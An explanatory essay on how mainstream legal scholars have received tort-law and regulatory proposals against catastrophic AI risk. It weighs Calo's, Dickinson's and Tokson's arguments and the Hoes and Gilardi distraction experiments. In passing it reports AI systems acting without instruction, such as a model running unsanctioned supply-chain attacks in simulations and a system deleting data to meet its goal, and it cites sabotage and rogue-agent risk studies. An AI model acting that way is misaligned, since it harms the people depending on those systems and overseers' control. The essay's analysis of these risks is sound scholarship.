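# How Mainstream Legal Scholars Have Received Proposals to Use Law Against Catastrophic AI Risk

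## What are the catastrophic-risk proposals, and who are the mainstream scholars judging them?

Since about 2023, a small group of scholars has argued that law should help prevent a catastrophe caused by AI. By catastrophe they mean harm on the scale of mass death, or a lasting loss of human control over AI systems. The risk of human extinction, the extreme case, is usually called existential risk. Much of the worry comes from the alignment problem, the unsolved technical task of getting an AI system to reliably pursue the goals people want it to. The rest comes largely from misuse, such as someone using a capable system to build a weapon or shut down a power grid.

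Scholars of technology, privacy and accident law had already written for years about AI's present harms, such as biased decisions, surveillance, errors and manipulation. They now read the newcomers' drafts on catastrophic risk, which they answer, cite or ignore, and occasionally they join the newcomers.

### Some legal vocabulary

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives the example of a surgeon who amputates the wrong leg. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges made most of it case by case.

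Negligence is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. A driver who kills someone while looking at a phone has very likely been negligent. To win, the plaintiff ordinarily has to prove that the driver owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury the law recognises.

Under strict liability, defendants are liable for the harm they cause even if they were careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of a neighbour's pet tiger. If it bites off your hand, the neighbour has to compensate you, however sturdy the cage was. Courts apply the rule to activities they regard as abnormally dangerous, such as blasting with dynamite, and a version of it to defective products.

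Punitive damages are money awarded on top of compensation for the victim's loss, to punish the defendant or deter others. Someone who carelessly does $3,000 of damage to a house usually owes the owner only $3,000, but someone who punches a stranger in the face might owe the dental bill and a further sum as punishment. Under current American law, a jury can award punitive damages only if the defendant acted with malice or recklessness, as Weil explained on the AI-risk podcast AXRP (*Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, 2024). The Constitution also limits how far they may exceed the compensation.

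Lawsuits of all these kinds come after somebody has been hurt. Ex ante regulation applies before any harm occurs, as when a state makes every new driver pass a test before getting a licence. For AI, the equivalents would be licences for developers, compulsory testing before release, and bans.

Preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. In a 2000 case cited in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), the Supreme Court held that federal car-safety rules blocked state-law claims against Honda over a car without an airbag, even though the statute's preemption clause did not expressly cover such claims. Congress can guard against that result with a savings clause, which preserves state law. Preemption matters for AI because anyone who relies on tort law relies on the states. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), Weil objected that that year's federal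 proposals for a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation would leave a vacuum where rules of accountability were starting to form.

### The five proposals

Weil, who came to AI from climate law, wants to rely mainly on tort law. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil 2024), a draft from January 2024, proposes that courts treat the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, which would bring strict liability, and that legislatures require developers to carry insurance. Because nobody could collect damages after a true catastrophe, it also proposes using punitive damages in smaller accidents to charge developers for the larger risks they ran. The *Oregon Law Review* is due to publish the article in 2027 under a new title, *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*.

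Two other works rely more on regulators than on courts. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Arbel, Tokson and Lin argue that government should regulate AI as a technology, starting while companies are still developing it, instead of regulating only particular uses such as hiring or lending. They favour precaution because AI's costs and benefits are uncertain and the worst outcomes are very bad. Noam Kolt's *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024) uses a term popularised by the writer Nassim Taleb for extreme events that are hard to foresee and easy to explain afterwards. Kolt found that American and European proposals dealt mainly with immediate harms, and he offered five principles to fill the gap. He argues that regulators should anticipate large-scale harm, use several kinds of rules in case some fail, choose rules that can grow with the technology, keep experimenting,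 and give worst cases more weight when comparing costs with benefits.

The remaining two proposals would change the legal status of AI systems themselves. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), by the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein, proposes giving artificial general intelligence (AGI) the rights to make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims, much as corporations can. Salib and Goldstein define AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. They reason that an AI with something to gain from trade has less reason to fight. Their case rests on human safety and does not depend on whether an AI is conscious.

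Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose that AI agents, which carry out computer tasks on their own, should refuse to break the law even when their users order them to, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. This proposal, called law-following AI, would place legal duties directly on machines, which no legal system now does in any general way.

These scholars all worry about catastrophe, but to quite different degrees. Salib and Goldstein focus on violent conflict between humans and AIs. Kolt's black swans include damage to democratic institutions and the spread of biased text, and Arbel and colleagues begin their list of risks with discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy. A scholar who finds extinction far-fetched could still accept a fair amount of the last two articles.

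### Who counts as mainstream

"Mainstream" here means established scholars of technology, privacy or tort law whose work on AI did not begin from catastrophic risk. The word implies nothing about who is right, or about how likely any of these scholars thinks a catastrophe is.

The best-known scholars of technology and privacy law include Ryan Calo, Margot Kaminski, Woodrow Hartzog, Neil Richards and Frank Pasquale. Arbel and colleagues cite examples of the field's earlier work in their footnotes. In 2014 Danielle Citron and Pasquale called for due process, the right to fair procedure, for people scored by automated systems. In 2021 Calo and Citron examined the legitimacy of government agencies that automate their decisions, and Kaminski and Jennifer Urban wrote about a right to contest an AI system's decisions. All three works concern decisions that a particular institution makes about particular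 people.

Scholars in the field had already proposed rules that apply before harm occurs. In 2017, Andrew Tutt suggested "an FDA for algorithms", named after the agency that approves medicines. Pasquale, with Gianclaudio Malgieri, later proposed licences for high-risk AI. Arbel and colleagues found that the field lacked a discussion of whether to regulate AI itself, as opposed to its applications. They use "systemic" for regulation that reaches research and development, and note that other scholars, including Kaminski and Urban, use the word for general rules as opposed to individual rights.

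Calo's book *Law and Technology* (2025) gives some idea of what this field expects from an argument. Daniel Gervais described its four-step method in a review for Jotwell, an online journal of short reviews by law professors. The scholar defines the technology, works out how it changes what people can do, states the values that shape the analysis, and only then chooses a legal response. Calo also warns of a "technological fog", misconceptions that make technology look inevitable and hide the people who make choices about it. A reader who shares that concern may well object to the opening of Salib and Goldstein's article, a series of forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Still, the book is one scholar's prescription. Gervais begins his review by complaining that the field has relied for decades on intuition and analogy, so plenty of mainstream work would also fall short of Calo's standard.

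American AI policy has relied on transparency, reducing bias, ethical principles and empowering people. In *Against AI Half Measures*, Hartzog, Richards and colleagues treat these steps as vital but insufficient, and they want lawmakers to set substantive limits. By that standard, voluntary commitments are not enough, and a proposal must bind companies through law.

Tort scholars came to the debate over catastrophic AI risk from work on machines that injure people. Ramakrishnan recounts in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that most scholarship on AI liability dealt with narrow systems, above all self-driving cars and medical devices. Mark Geistfeld of New York University wrote about self-driving cars in 2017. Catherine Sharkey, also at New York University, has written on AI in medical devices, and Bryan Choi of Ohio State on whether AI developers should answer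 to a professional standard, as doctors do. Few tort scholars had dealt with foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind today's chatbots and agents, except to ask who is liable for what a chatbot says.

This field expects a proposal to work in a courtroom. Somebody must have suffered a loss, a lawyer must be able to prove what caused it, and an insurer should be able to price the risk. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors that publishes influential statements of the law, began a project on AI liability in 2024. Its *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* page limits the project to bodily injury and property damage. Geistfeld, who leads the project, explained at the launch that there were too few decided cases to restate, so it would offer principles grounded in the common law, the law that judges make. Much of this work shows confidence in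 existing doctrine. Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that conventional tort principles can settle many of the questions AI raises, and Sharma, Sharkey and colleagues (2024) discussed the subject with Choi on a conference panel titled "Old Laws, New Tech".

Tort scholars were already arguing about strict liability for AI when Weil called for it. An abstract on the American Law Institute's page describes what it calls "mainstream tort theory", which holds that strict liability is justified for businesses that sell AI systems because the systems' decisions are opaque and victims will rarely be able to prove negligence. The abstract criticises that theory for ignoring its effect on the cost of insurance. Weil's plan was new in that it would make defendants pay for catastrophes that had not happened.

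### How reception shows itself

Direct replies are the clearest evidence of how scholars have received these proposals, but there are few of them. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, May 2024) gave tort law an important but secondary role, mainly to fill gaps until regulation arrives. Three months later, Weil (2024) replied in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, "I disagree." Both sides already took severe risks from advanced AI seriously, so the exchange doesn't show how scholars who don't take them seriously view such proposals.

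General essays are more common and harder to interpret. Their writers tend to criticize the idea of existential risk, or AI policy as a whole, without naming any of the five proposals. An objection to talk of extinction may not weaken a proposal if its author also cites fraud, cyberattacks or faulty infrastructure as reasons for it, as Arbel and colleagues and Kolt do.

Workshops and invited talks show at least that people were willing to listen. Salib and Goldstein thank audiences at Fordham and Maryland law schools, as well as three organisations where catastrophic risk was already a central concern, the Center for AI Safety and two Oxford institutes. Weil spoke at Harvard Law School on 27 February 2026, but the invitation is weak evidence of what the faculty thinks, because one sponsor of the series was AISST, a student AI safety group, according to the school's notice for the talk, *Tort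 Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

Placements, meaning which law review accepts an article, and citations are also evidence of how scholars received a proposal. Students choose the articles at most American law reviews, so a placement is limited evidence of what professors think. Citations vary a great deal in meaning. Arbel and colleagues cite Kolt as one of two "notable exceptions" to the silence of legal scholars, which is praise. Ramakrishnan lists Weil among the supporters of strict liability in order to argue for negligence. Thanks in an opening footnote are weaker evidence still. Arbel and colleagues thank the privacy scholars Daniel Solove and Paul Ohm, which shows that the two helped in some way but not that they agreed.

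Ramakrishnan is also the best example of how far the two groups overlap. The Berkman Klein Center's *Ketan Ramakrishnan* page describes a Yale law professor whose listed interests begin with torts and who works under Geistfeld as associate reporter on the American Law Institute's project. That record makes Ramakrishnan a mainstream tort scholar. But Ramakrishnan also co-wrote the proposal for law-following AI, and the 2026 article on negligence names biological catastrophe among the gravest risks of frontier AI and ends with a call for ex ante regulation. Its acknowledgements include tort theorists such as John Goldberg and Ben Zipursky, AI-risk researchers such as Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, and Weil. Putting Ramakrishnan on either side of a count for and against the catastrophic-risk proposals would leave out part of this record.

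## Is catastrophic AI risk too speculative for law to act on?

Ryan Calo took up this question in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017), years before any of the five proposals existed. The essay mapped the legal problems that AI was raising, such as biased decisions, safety certification and lost jobs, and ended with a section on what it called the "AI apocalypse". Calo's main target was the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) warned that machines far cleverer than people might turn against them. Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had repeated the warning. Calo's argument is therefore about extinction by AI in general, and it applies to the later proposals only so far as they depend on that idea.

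Calo said he had no formal training in AI and took his technical points from computer scientists. Most of those points were about what researchers knew how to build in 2017, so readers can check them against what researchers have built since.

### Calo's doubts, nine years later

Calo argued that nobody knew of a path to a machine that could rival people in every domain. A computer could beat anyone at chess because engineers had designed it for chess, and no research at the time showed a way to model the whole intelligence of even a lower mammal. According to Calo, the "mainstream AI community" thought machines capable of intending harm were hundreds of years away, and almost none of the people warning about them had ever worked in the field.

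This part of the argument has held up worst. Companies now sell single systems that hold conversations, write software and answer law exams, though nobody designed them for any one of these tasks. Even opponents of new AI legislation accept that this has happened. *Law Proofing the Future*, law professor Gregory Dickinson's January 2026 attack on technology-specific statutes, cites studies in which language models scored in the top tenth on the bar exam and passed for human in conversation more than half the time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is running out of tests hard enough to measure how well its models do AI research. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's latest safety assessment from the blog ai.rud.is, describes the best of those tests as saturated. People still dispute whether such systems match humans at everything and what "general"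 intelligence would mean, but the claim that nothing was leading toward it has failed.

Lawyers who defer to the experts on catastrophic AI risk, as Calo did, no longer get a single answer. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who are critical of talk about extinction, list Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent researchers, among the people who signed public warnings about AI in 2023. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the danger that AI agents inside the companies might go rogue. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, published the study as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). None of this proves that the worried experts are right.

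Calo also doubted that a superintelligent machine, even if engineers could build one, would want to rule the world unless somebody programmed it to. Calo quoted Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Facebook, as pointing out that computers have no testosterone. Calo is still right about malice, since nobody has found an AI system that hates people or is bent on conquest.

The problem with Calo's argument is the phrase "unless somebody programmed it to". Modern systems get their behavior from training, not from developers writing it line by line, and some of it is behavior nobody asked for. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. In such attacks, the intruder tampers with software that the real target relies on. Because the finding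 comes from simulations and compares one model with its predecessors, it is little evidence of what ordinary users should expect. Still, it is an example of a system taking hostile action without instructions to do so, which Calo's argument did not allow for.

The developers' own estimates have moved the same way. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is. The company assigns these verbal ratings itself, and outsiders have not always accepted them. In May, reviewers at METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report had not adequately supported a rating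 of "very low" for a different danger, the automation of AI research by AI. The rated risk of misalignment is still low, but the critics whom Calo followed in 2017 saw no reason to expect a machine to seek domination unless somebody programmed it to, and by 2026 a leading developer was publishing 186 pages on misalignment and related dangers.

Calo then turned to the best-known story in Bostrom's book, in which someone tells an all-powerful AI to make paperclips and it destroys the Earth mining for materials. Calo granted that the story has some appeal, since computers do what people tell them to do and not what people want, but objected that the machine would have to be so primitive that it pursued one arbitrary goal without question, and yet so advanced that it could outwit all of humanity. Calo thought that combination about as unlikely as a machine bent on world domination.

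Calo's point counts against the paperclip fable, but not against the broader worry that AI systems may fail to do what people want. The leading systems take instructions in ordinary language and usually grasp what the speaker meant, so they poorly fit the fable's picture of a brilliant machine that takes orders too literally. But a system can understand an intention without acting on it, just as a salesman who games the bonus scheme knows what the boss wanted. Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, draws the same comparison with human agents and corporations, which often fail to serve the people they work for, and adds examples from machines. One system, trained to sort data quickly, deleted the data because that was quickest. That system was simple and its failure harmed nobody, but taken with AISI's simulations, it suggests that more capable systems may still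 fail, though in different ways from the paperclip-maker.

Calo took most seriously the risk of a person or group misusing AI. An attacker might compromise nuclear security, destabilise markets through trading algorithms or spread lies that incite violence. Even so, Calo thought the path from such acts to the end of humanity was narrow, "and for now the stuff of graphic novels".

The evidence has grown fastest here. In 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. The model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, and the next best model averaged 16. While still testing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level of cyber ability. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without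 human help. Safeguards against misuse have also lapsed. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the automatic filters that guard against help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

AISI's simulated networks, as it acknowledges, lacked active defenders, defensive software and any penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not translate directly to a bank or a power company. Even a successful attack on a power company would be far from causing extinction, so Calo's path remains narrow. But the proposals mostly address a wider range of harms, including mass death short of extinction, and the misuse that Calo already found worrying is enough to support them.

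No AI system had caused a catastrophe by December 2026. Calo would have predicted this, but so would many of the people Calo criticised, because they feared systems more capable than any that existed in 2017. The absence of a disaster is therefore weak evidence for either side.

The strongest argument in Calo's essay, by its own account, is that concern about an AI apocalypse takes attention away from AI's present harms. That argument could hold even if every technical doubt about the apocalypse failed. Calo also wrote that any risk to humanity makes some thought and debate worthwhile, and that a remote chance of enormous loss perhaps deserves some attention. Even by Calo's own account, then, doubts about likelihood do not justify ignoring the subject.

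### The case for waiting

Calo doubted one forecast, while Dickinson doubts more broadly that lawmakers can forecast technology well enough to write good rules about it. Dickinson never discusses extinction by AI or names any of the five proposals, but the argument, if sound, applies to several of them.

Dickinson opens with a history in which new technologies bring wonder, then fear, then bad laws. The Catholic Church first praised the printing press as a divine art and later drew up an index of forbidden books. In 1899 a Brooklyn newspaper warned that magazines were spreading "brain-rot". Legislators responded to passenger lifts with detailed rules about ropes, brakes and operators, and New York barred women from operating lifts before seven in the morning. Dickinson borrows the idea of probability neglect from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. It is the habit of reacting to how frightening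 a harm is while ignoring how unlikely it is. On this account, politicians have every incentive to share the public's fear and legislate on it.

The argument draws its theory from the economist Friedrich Hayek. To write a good rule for self-driving cars, lawmakers would need to know how the sensors and software work, but also how much risk different people will accept, what they would trade for convenience, and how local roads and weather matter. That second kind of knowledge is scattered among millions of people, some of whom don't know their own preferences until they have to choose, and no legislature can collect it. Dickinson notes that scientists still disagree, after decades of research, about whether moderate drinking is good for you, and asks what hope there is for wise rules on generative AI.

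Mistaken laws are hard to undo. Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986 to catch hackers. Ten years later it extended the statute to almost any computer connected to the internet, and as computers spread into offices, employers and prosecutors began to use it against workers who had only broken a company's computer policy. The Supreme Court did not narrow it until 2021. Dickinson proposes letting innovation go ahead until it demonstrably causes harm, and then having courts apply the general rules of tort, contract and fraud.

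A mainstream scholar who worries mostly about present harms could not comfortably rely on Dickinson's article, because Dickinson is as suspicious of laws against algorithmic discrimination and deepfakes as of any other technology-specific statute. Calo wrote the 2017 essay for a symposium called "Future-Proofing Law", which Dickinson cites as an example of the attitude the article opposes. Calo was glad that policymakers had noticed AI early, while Dickinson would rather they had left it alone.

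Dickinson thinks law should respond to real injuries, not presumed ones. This objection applies most strongly to Arbel, Tokson and Lin, who want regulators to act while companies are still developing the technology, and to Kolt, who wants regulators to anticipate rare disasters. It applies less to Weil's reliance on courts. Dickinson even counts strict liability for physical injuries among the reasonable options for AI, though without recommending it. But Weil also wants compulsory insurance, which requires a statute, and damages that reflect disasters that have not happened.

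The historical examples are weaker evidence than they seem. Printing, novels and comic books could hardly have killed millions before anyone could correct a mistake about them. Lifts could kill, and Dickinson acknowledges that the early ones, built mainly to carry freight, often failed disastrously. Some of the statutes Dickinson discusses required safety clutches and automatic doors, and Dickinson concedes that unwise safety standards were not the main danger. History also leaves out the disasters that laws prevented, which weakens Dickinson's claim that technological progress is no chronicle of disasters narrowly averted by early legislation. Dickinson makes much the same point when criticising the Food and Drug Administration, the American regulator of medicines, because nobody can count the patients who would have lived if the agency had approved a drug sooner.

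The main problem with waiting for harm is that it works only if people can survive the first harm and learn from it. Dickinson gives no reason to think this will always be true of AI, and doesn't need one for the article's examples of defamation, car crashes and misleading websites. The case for waiting is reasonable in those examples but much weaker for an engineered pandemic. Even then, Hayek's point still has some weight, because the less lawmakers know about how a catastrophe would happen, the more likely they are to write a rule that burdens everyone without preventing any harm.

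### How good are the forecasts?

Policy and technology scholars have also examined the warnings themselves. Milton Mueller, who has studied information technology policy for four decades, published an article on the existential threat from AI in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* in late 2025. According to Georgia Tech, Mueller's university, Mueller had never seen anyone describe a technology as a harbinger of doom before. Mueller found that people could not agree on what artificial general intelligence is, and concluded that society shapes how far AI can go. On this view, policy should depend on the particular application, which is close to the approach that Arbel and colleagues set out to replace.

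The largest literature review here is by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, who study how societies assess new technologies. In September 2024 they searched the academic databases Scopus and Web of Science for papers on AI and existential or catastrophic risk, and found 233 entries. After removing 45 duplicates and screening the abstracts, they read 110 papers closely and kept 81. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper and recorded how it defined AI, how it treated time and probability, and whether it considered the money, hardware and institutions that an uncontrollable AI would need.

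Bareis and colleagues found that many of the papers they reviewed moved from discussing capable machines to discussing conscious ones without explaining how one leads to the other. Almost none considered material constraints such as chips, energy and investment. Numerical estimates were common. One philosopher argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, while another paper, in the reviewers' summary, held that a certain way of building AI could cut the risk of catastrophe to about 0.05 per cent. The reviewers think such figures make guesses look precise and press readers to act. They also credit exceptions such as the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that a runaway growth in machine intelligence would run into physical limits and diminishing returns on research.

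This is a fair warning to legal scholars who borrow such numbers. It is relevant to Salib and Goldstein, whose article opens with forecasts of when AGI will arrive, although the review covers the general literature on existential risk and doesn't assess their proposal. The objection about consciousness doesn't apply to their argument, which doesn't depend on consciousness.

The method also limits what the review can establish. By design, it covered only journal articles in the two databases, though much of the debate happens elsewhere, and it stopped in September 2024. It therefore leaves out company risk reports and AISI's simulations, which came later and are not journal articles. The reviewers set out to analyse assumptions and rhetoric, and they hold that these futures can't be proved or disproved, only judged more or less plausible. A reader may accept all their findings on the 81 papers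 and still think, based on evidence from the models themselves, that the risk is worth some regulation.

### Has law acted on risks this uncertain before?

Tokson, who co-wrote the proposal for systemic regulation, defended acting on uncertain risks in a September 2024 article on the website Lawfare. The article responds to the computer scientists behind the newsletter *AI Snake Oil*, who argued that the state should not restrict freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. It does not address Calo and predates Dickinson, but it addresses the question central to both, which is whether law can act before anyone can reliably quantify a danger.

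Tokson argues that law has often acted on speculative risks, as when policymakers responded to climate change, pandemics and genetic modification without precise probabilities. Where a new technology carries a nontrivial risk of catastrophe that nobody can quantify, Tokson recommends maximin, the rule of choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Suppose a government can wait or regulate. Waiting may bring great wealth or a catastrophe, while regulating may bring moderate wealth or some lost growth. Under maximin, the government compares only the worst outcomes, catastrophe and lost growth, and so it regulates.

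Not all of the precedents fit AI. Climate scientists have a physical theory of warming and a long temperature record, and they are uncertain largely about how much and how fast the planet will warm. Pandemics have happened many times, so epidemiologists can at least count them. Catastrophic AI risk has no settled theory and no past catastrophes to count, and Tokson concedes that it is more uncertain than the other cases.

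Genetic modification is the closest precedent, because governments made rules for it without first suffering a disaster. A sceptic would pick the same precedent. Dickinson cites biotechnology as a field in which science advanced faster than the statutes, leaving regulators to apply old rules or improvise with guidance. The example therefore shows that law can act on a danger of this kind, which is all Tokson needs to show, but it does not settle whether acting was wise.

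Tokson also denies that estimates of extinction risk are arbitrary. Forecasters can estimate the probabilities that someone will build AI more capable than people, that it will be misaligned, and that humanity will then die out, and multiply them. There is some precedent for each step. Machines already beat people in narrow domains, existing systems have misbehaved, and species have often driven less capable ones to extinction.

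Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but it compounds their errors. For example, invented probabilities of 20, 20 and 25 per cent multiply to 1 per cent. If each could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true answer could be anywhere from about 0.04 to 27 per cent. That range runs from a risk many people would ignore to one that would justify almost any precaution. The last step also has the weakest historical precedent, since no extinct species designed its successor or could test it first. Tokson admits that none of these cases is the same as extinction by AI.

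Tokson also relies on a survey in which, Tokson reports, a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or its equivalent at 10 per cent or more. That is a striking opinion for a profession to hold about its own work, and legislators would be foolish to ignore it. But it is still an opinion, and the forecasts of AGI's arrival that Bareis and colleagues collected vary so widely that the researchers doubt such forecasts are useful guidance.

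Maximin does not settle the question either, because it applies only to nontrivial risks, and Calo disputed that catastrophic AI risk is one. The record since 2017 helps Tokson more than any analogy does, because it makes the risk harder to dismiss as trivial, even if nobody can say how large it is. Maximin also ignores the benefits a precaution gives up, so Dickinson's complaint about lost medicines and stifled experiments is strongest against it. Tokson allows that regulation would be unjustified if policymakers judged that the benefits it blocked outweighed the harms it prevented, which is ordinary cost-benefit reasoning.

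The evidence needed to justify a law should therefore depend on what the law demands. A duty to test a model before release imposes a fairly small burden if the fears turn out to be mistaken, while a ban may impose a large one. The kind of law also matters, because no one can sue over a simulated attack that injured nobody, but a legislature may treat it as a reason to require safeguards. SB 1047, the California bill that Tokson endorsed as a small step in the right direction, was of the less burdensome kind. It would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

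## Does attention to catastrophe come at the expense of present harms?

A legislature that takes up a bill on catastrophic AI risk uses hearings and staff time that it could have used for something else. In 2017, Calo considered this opportunity cost the strongest argument against worrying much about an AI apocalypse.

Calo had made a similar argument in a 2016 article with Kate Crawford, who studies AI's social effects. They wrote that fears about AI's future impacts were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. In the 2017 essay, Calo added that such fears could also lead policymakers and research funders to neglect AI's immediate harms. He quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who thinks the real problem is that computers are too stupid and have already taken over the world.

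Calo repeated the argument in the magazine Undark in 2023, in reply to a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety. The statement, signed by hundreds of AI scientists and a number of technology executives, called for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Calo listed things AI was already doing, such as making errors, discriminating, helping governments and companies watch people, and displacing workers. Calo granted that society can in theory attend to both, but wrote that "in practice, money and attention are finite", and thought the signers seemed to concede this by using the word "priority".

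Calo was answering that statement, not a legal proposal. He predicts that action on extinction would consist of vague white papers, workshops led by philosophers and donations to sympathetic computer science labs. None of the five proposals fits that description. Strict liability and compulsory insurance, for example, would cost developers money even if no catastrophe came. But such proposals take up legislators' and scholars' time, so the point about opportunity cost applies to them too.

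A committee of Britain's House of Lords found fears that AI threatens human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. The committee added that nobody could rule out catastrophic risks.

### What the argument assumes

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) tried to state the distraction argument in a testable form. They worked from a *Nature* editorial, a blog post and a news report, so their version is not Calo's. In their version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, helps technology executives dominate policy debates while calling for self-regulation, leads companies to frame public discussion around future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for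 future systems. The argument assumes that these effects distract from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues asked whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT explains both the growth and the worry about existential risk. On whether politicians are distracted, they point to California, whose governor vetoed SB 1047 but signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content. They judge the distraction argument largely unsupported, but concede that some distraction is possible because a measure that helps with present harms, such as removing bias from training data, may do little against extinction. One of them, Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

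Calo's own version depends on three claims: that money and attention are scarce, that concern about catastrophe has drawn them away from present harms, and that the present harms deserved them more. Scarcity is hard to dispute, but it doesn't prove that anything was diverted. The mathematician Olle Häggström explains why with two models of attention in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024). In the first, attention is a fixed pool, so every gain for one field is a loss for the other. In the second, interest in one field raises interest in the whole subject, and some of it reaches the other field.

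Suppose a legislature holds 100 hours of hearings on AI. If that total is fixed, 20 hours on catastrophe leave 80 for other AI issues, such as bias, surveillance and jobs. But if alarm about catastrophe leads the legislature to hold 150 hours, it could spend 40 on catastrophe and still have 110 for those other issues. The extra 50 hours would have to come from subjects outside AI, perhaps schools or roads. Häggström, whose sympathies are mostly with AI safety, treats whether the total is fixed or can grow as an empirical question.

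### What happens when people read about extinction

The best evidence on this question comes from members of the public. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for ideology and gender and let nobody take part twice. They registered 69 hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards.

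Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that what each group read would differ in topic but not in tone or slant. One group read five headlines, with their opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Another read five about present dangers, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none.

Participants then rated existential risks, present harms and benefits. In the first study, they rated how capable AI was of causing each. Hoes and Gilardi came to suspect that this question mixed up probability and seriousness, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third study included all three questions.

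The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows the effect of the same headlines on ratings of present harms. The adjusted P value is roughly the probability of seeing a result at least this strong if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses tested. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

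| Rating of present harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact if they happen | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
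| Impact if they happen | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If talk of extinction distracted people, the changes should be negative. Six of the seven are positive, although only the first is clearly different from zero. The other is a fall of 0.42 in the second study, which just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the larger third study did not reproduce it. The article's title is therefore a little too strong, as are similar statements in its introduction and discussion. Hoes and Gilardi are more careful when reporting their results, concluding only that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. Participants in the third study also thought AI more likely to cause present harms than existential ones, whatever they had read.

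The experiments have a more serious limitation as a test of Calo's argument. Participants could rate every danger highly, whereas Calo was writing about limited resources. Hoes and Gilardi included ranking questions, which force a choice, but their test of distraction uses the ratings. Participants also read only five headlines, and months of alarming coverage might affect them differently. In the University of Zurich's press release about the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

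### The evidence from 2023

Häggström and Swoboda et al. also rely on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald. Interest in existential risk had jumped that spring, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and leading researchers signed two open letters about the dangers of AI. Grunewald looked for signs that present harms had lost out since then.

Grunewald looked first at policy. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, dealt with bias, fraud and job displacement, although the international AI Safety Summit in Britain soon afterwards concentrated on catastrophic risk. Google searches for present harms and for their best-known critics mostly held steady or rose. Several of those critics gained Twitter followers faster than before, and the Ford and MacArthur foundations made new grants to organisations working on present harms. Grunewald also considered whether concern about climate change had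 drawn attention away from air pollution, but found the comparison inconclusive.

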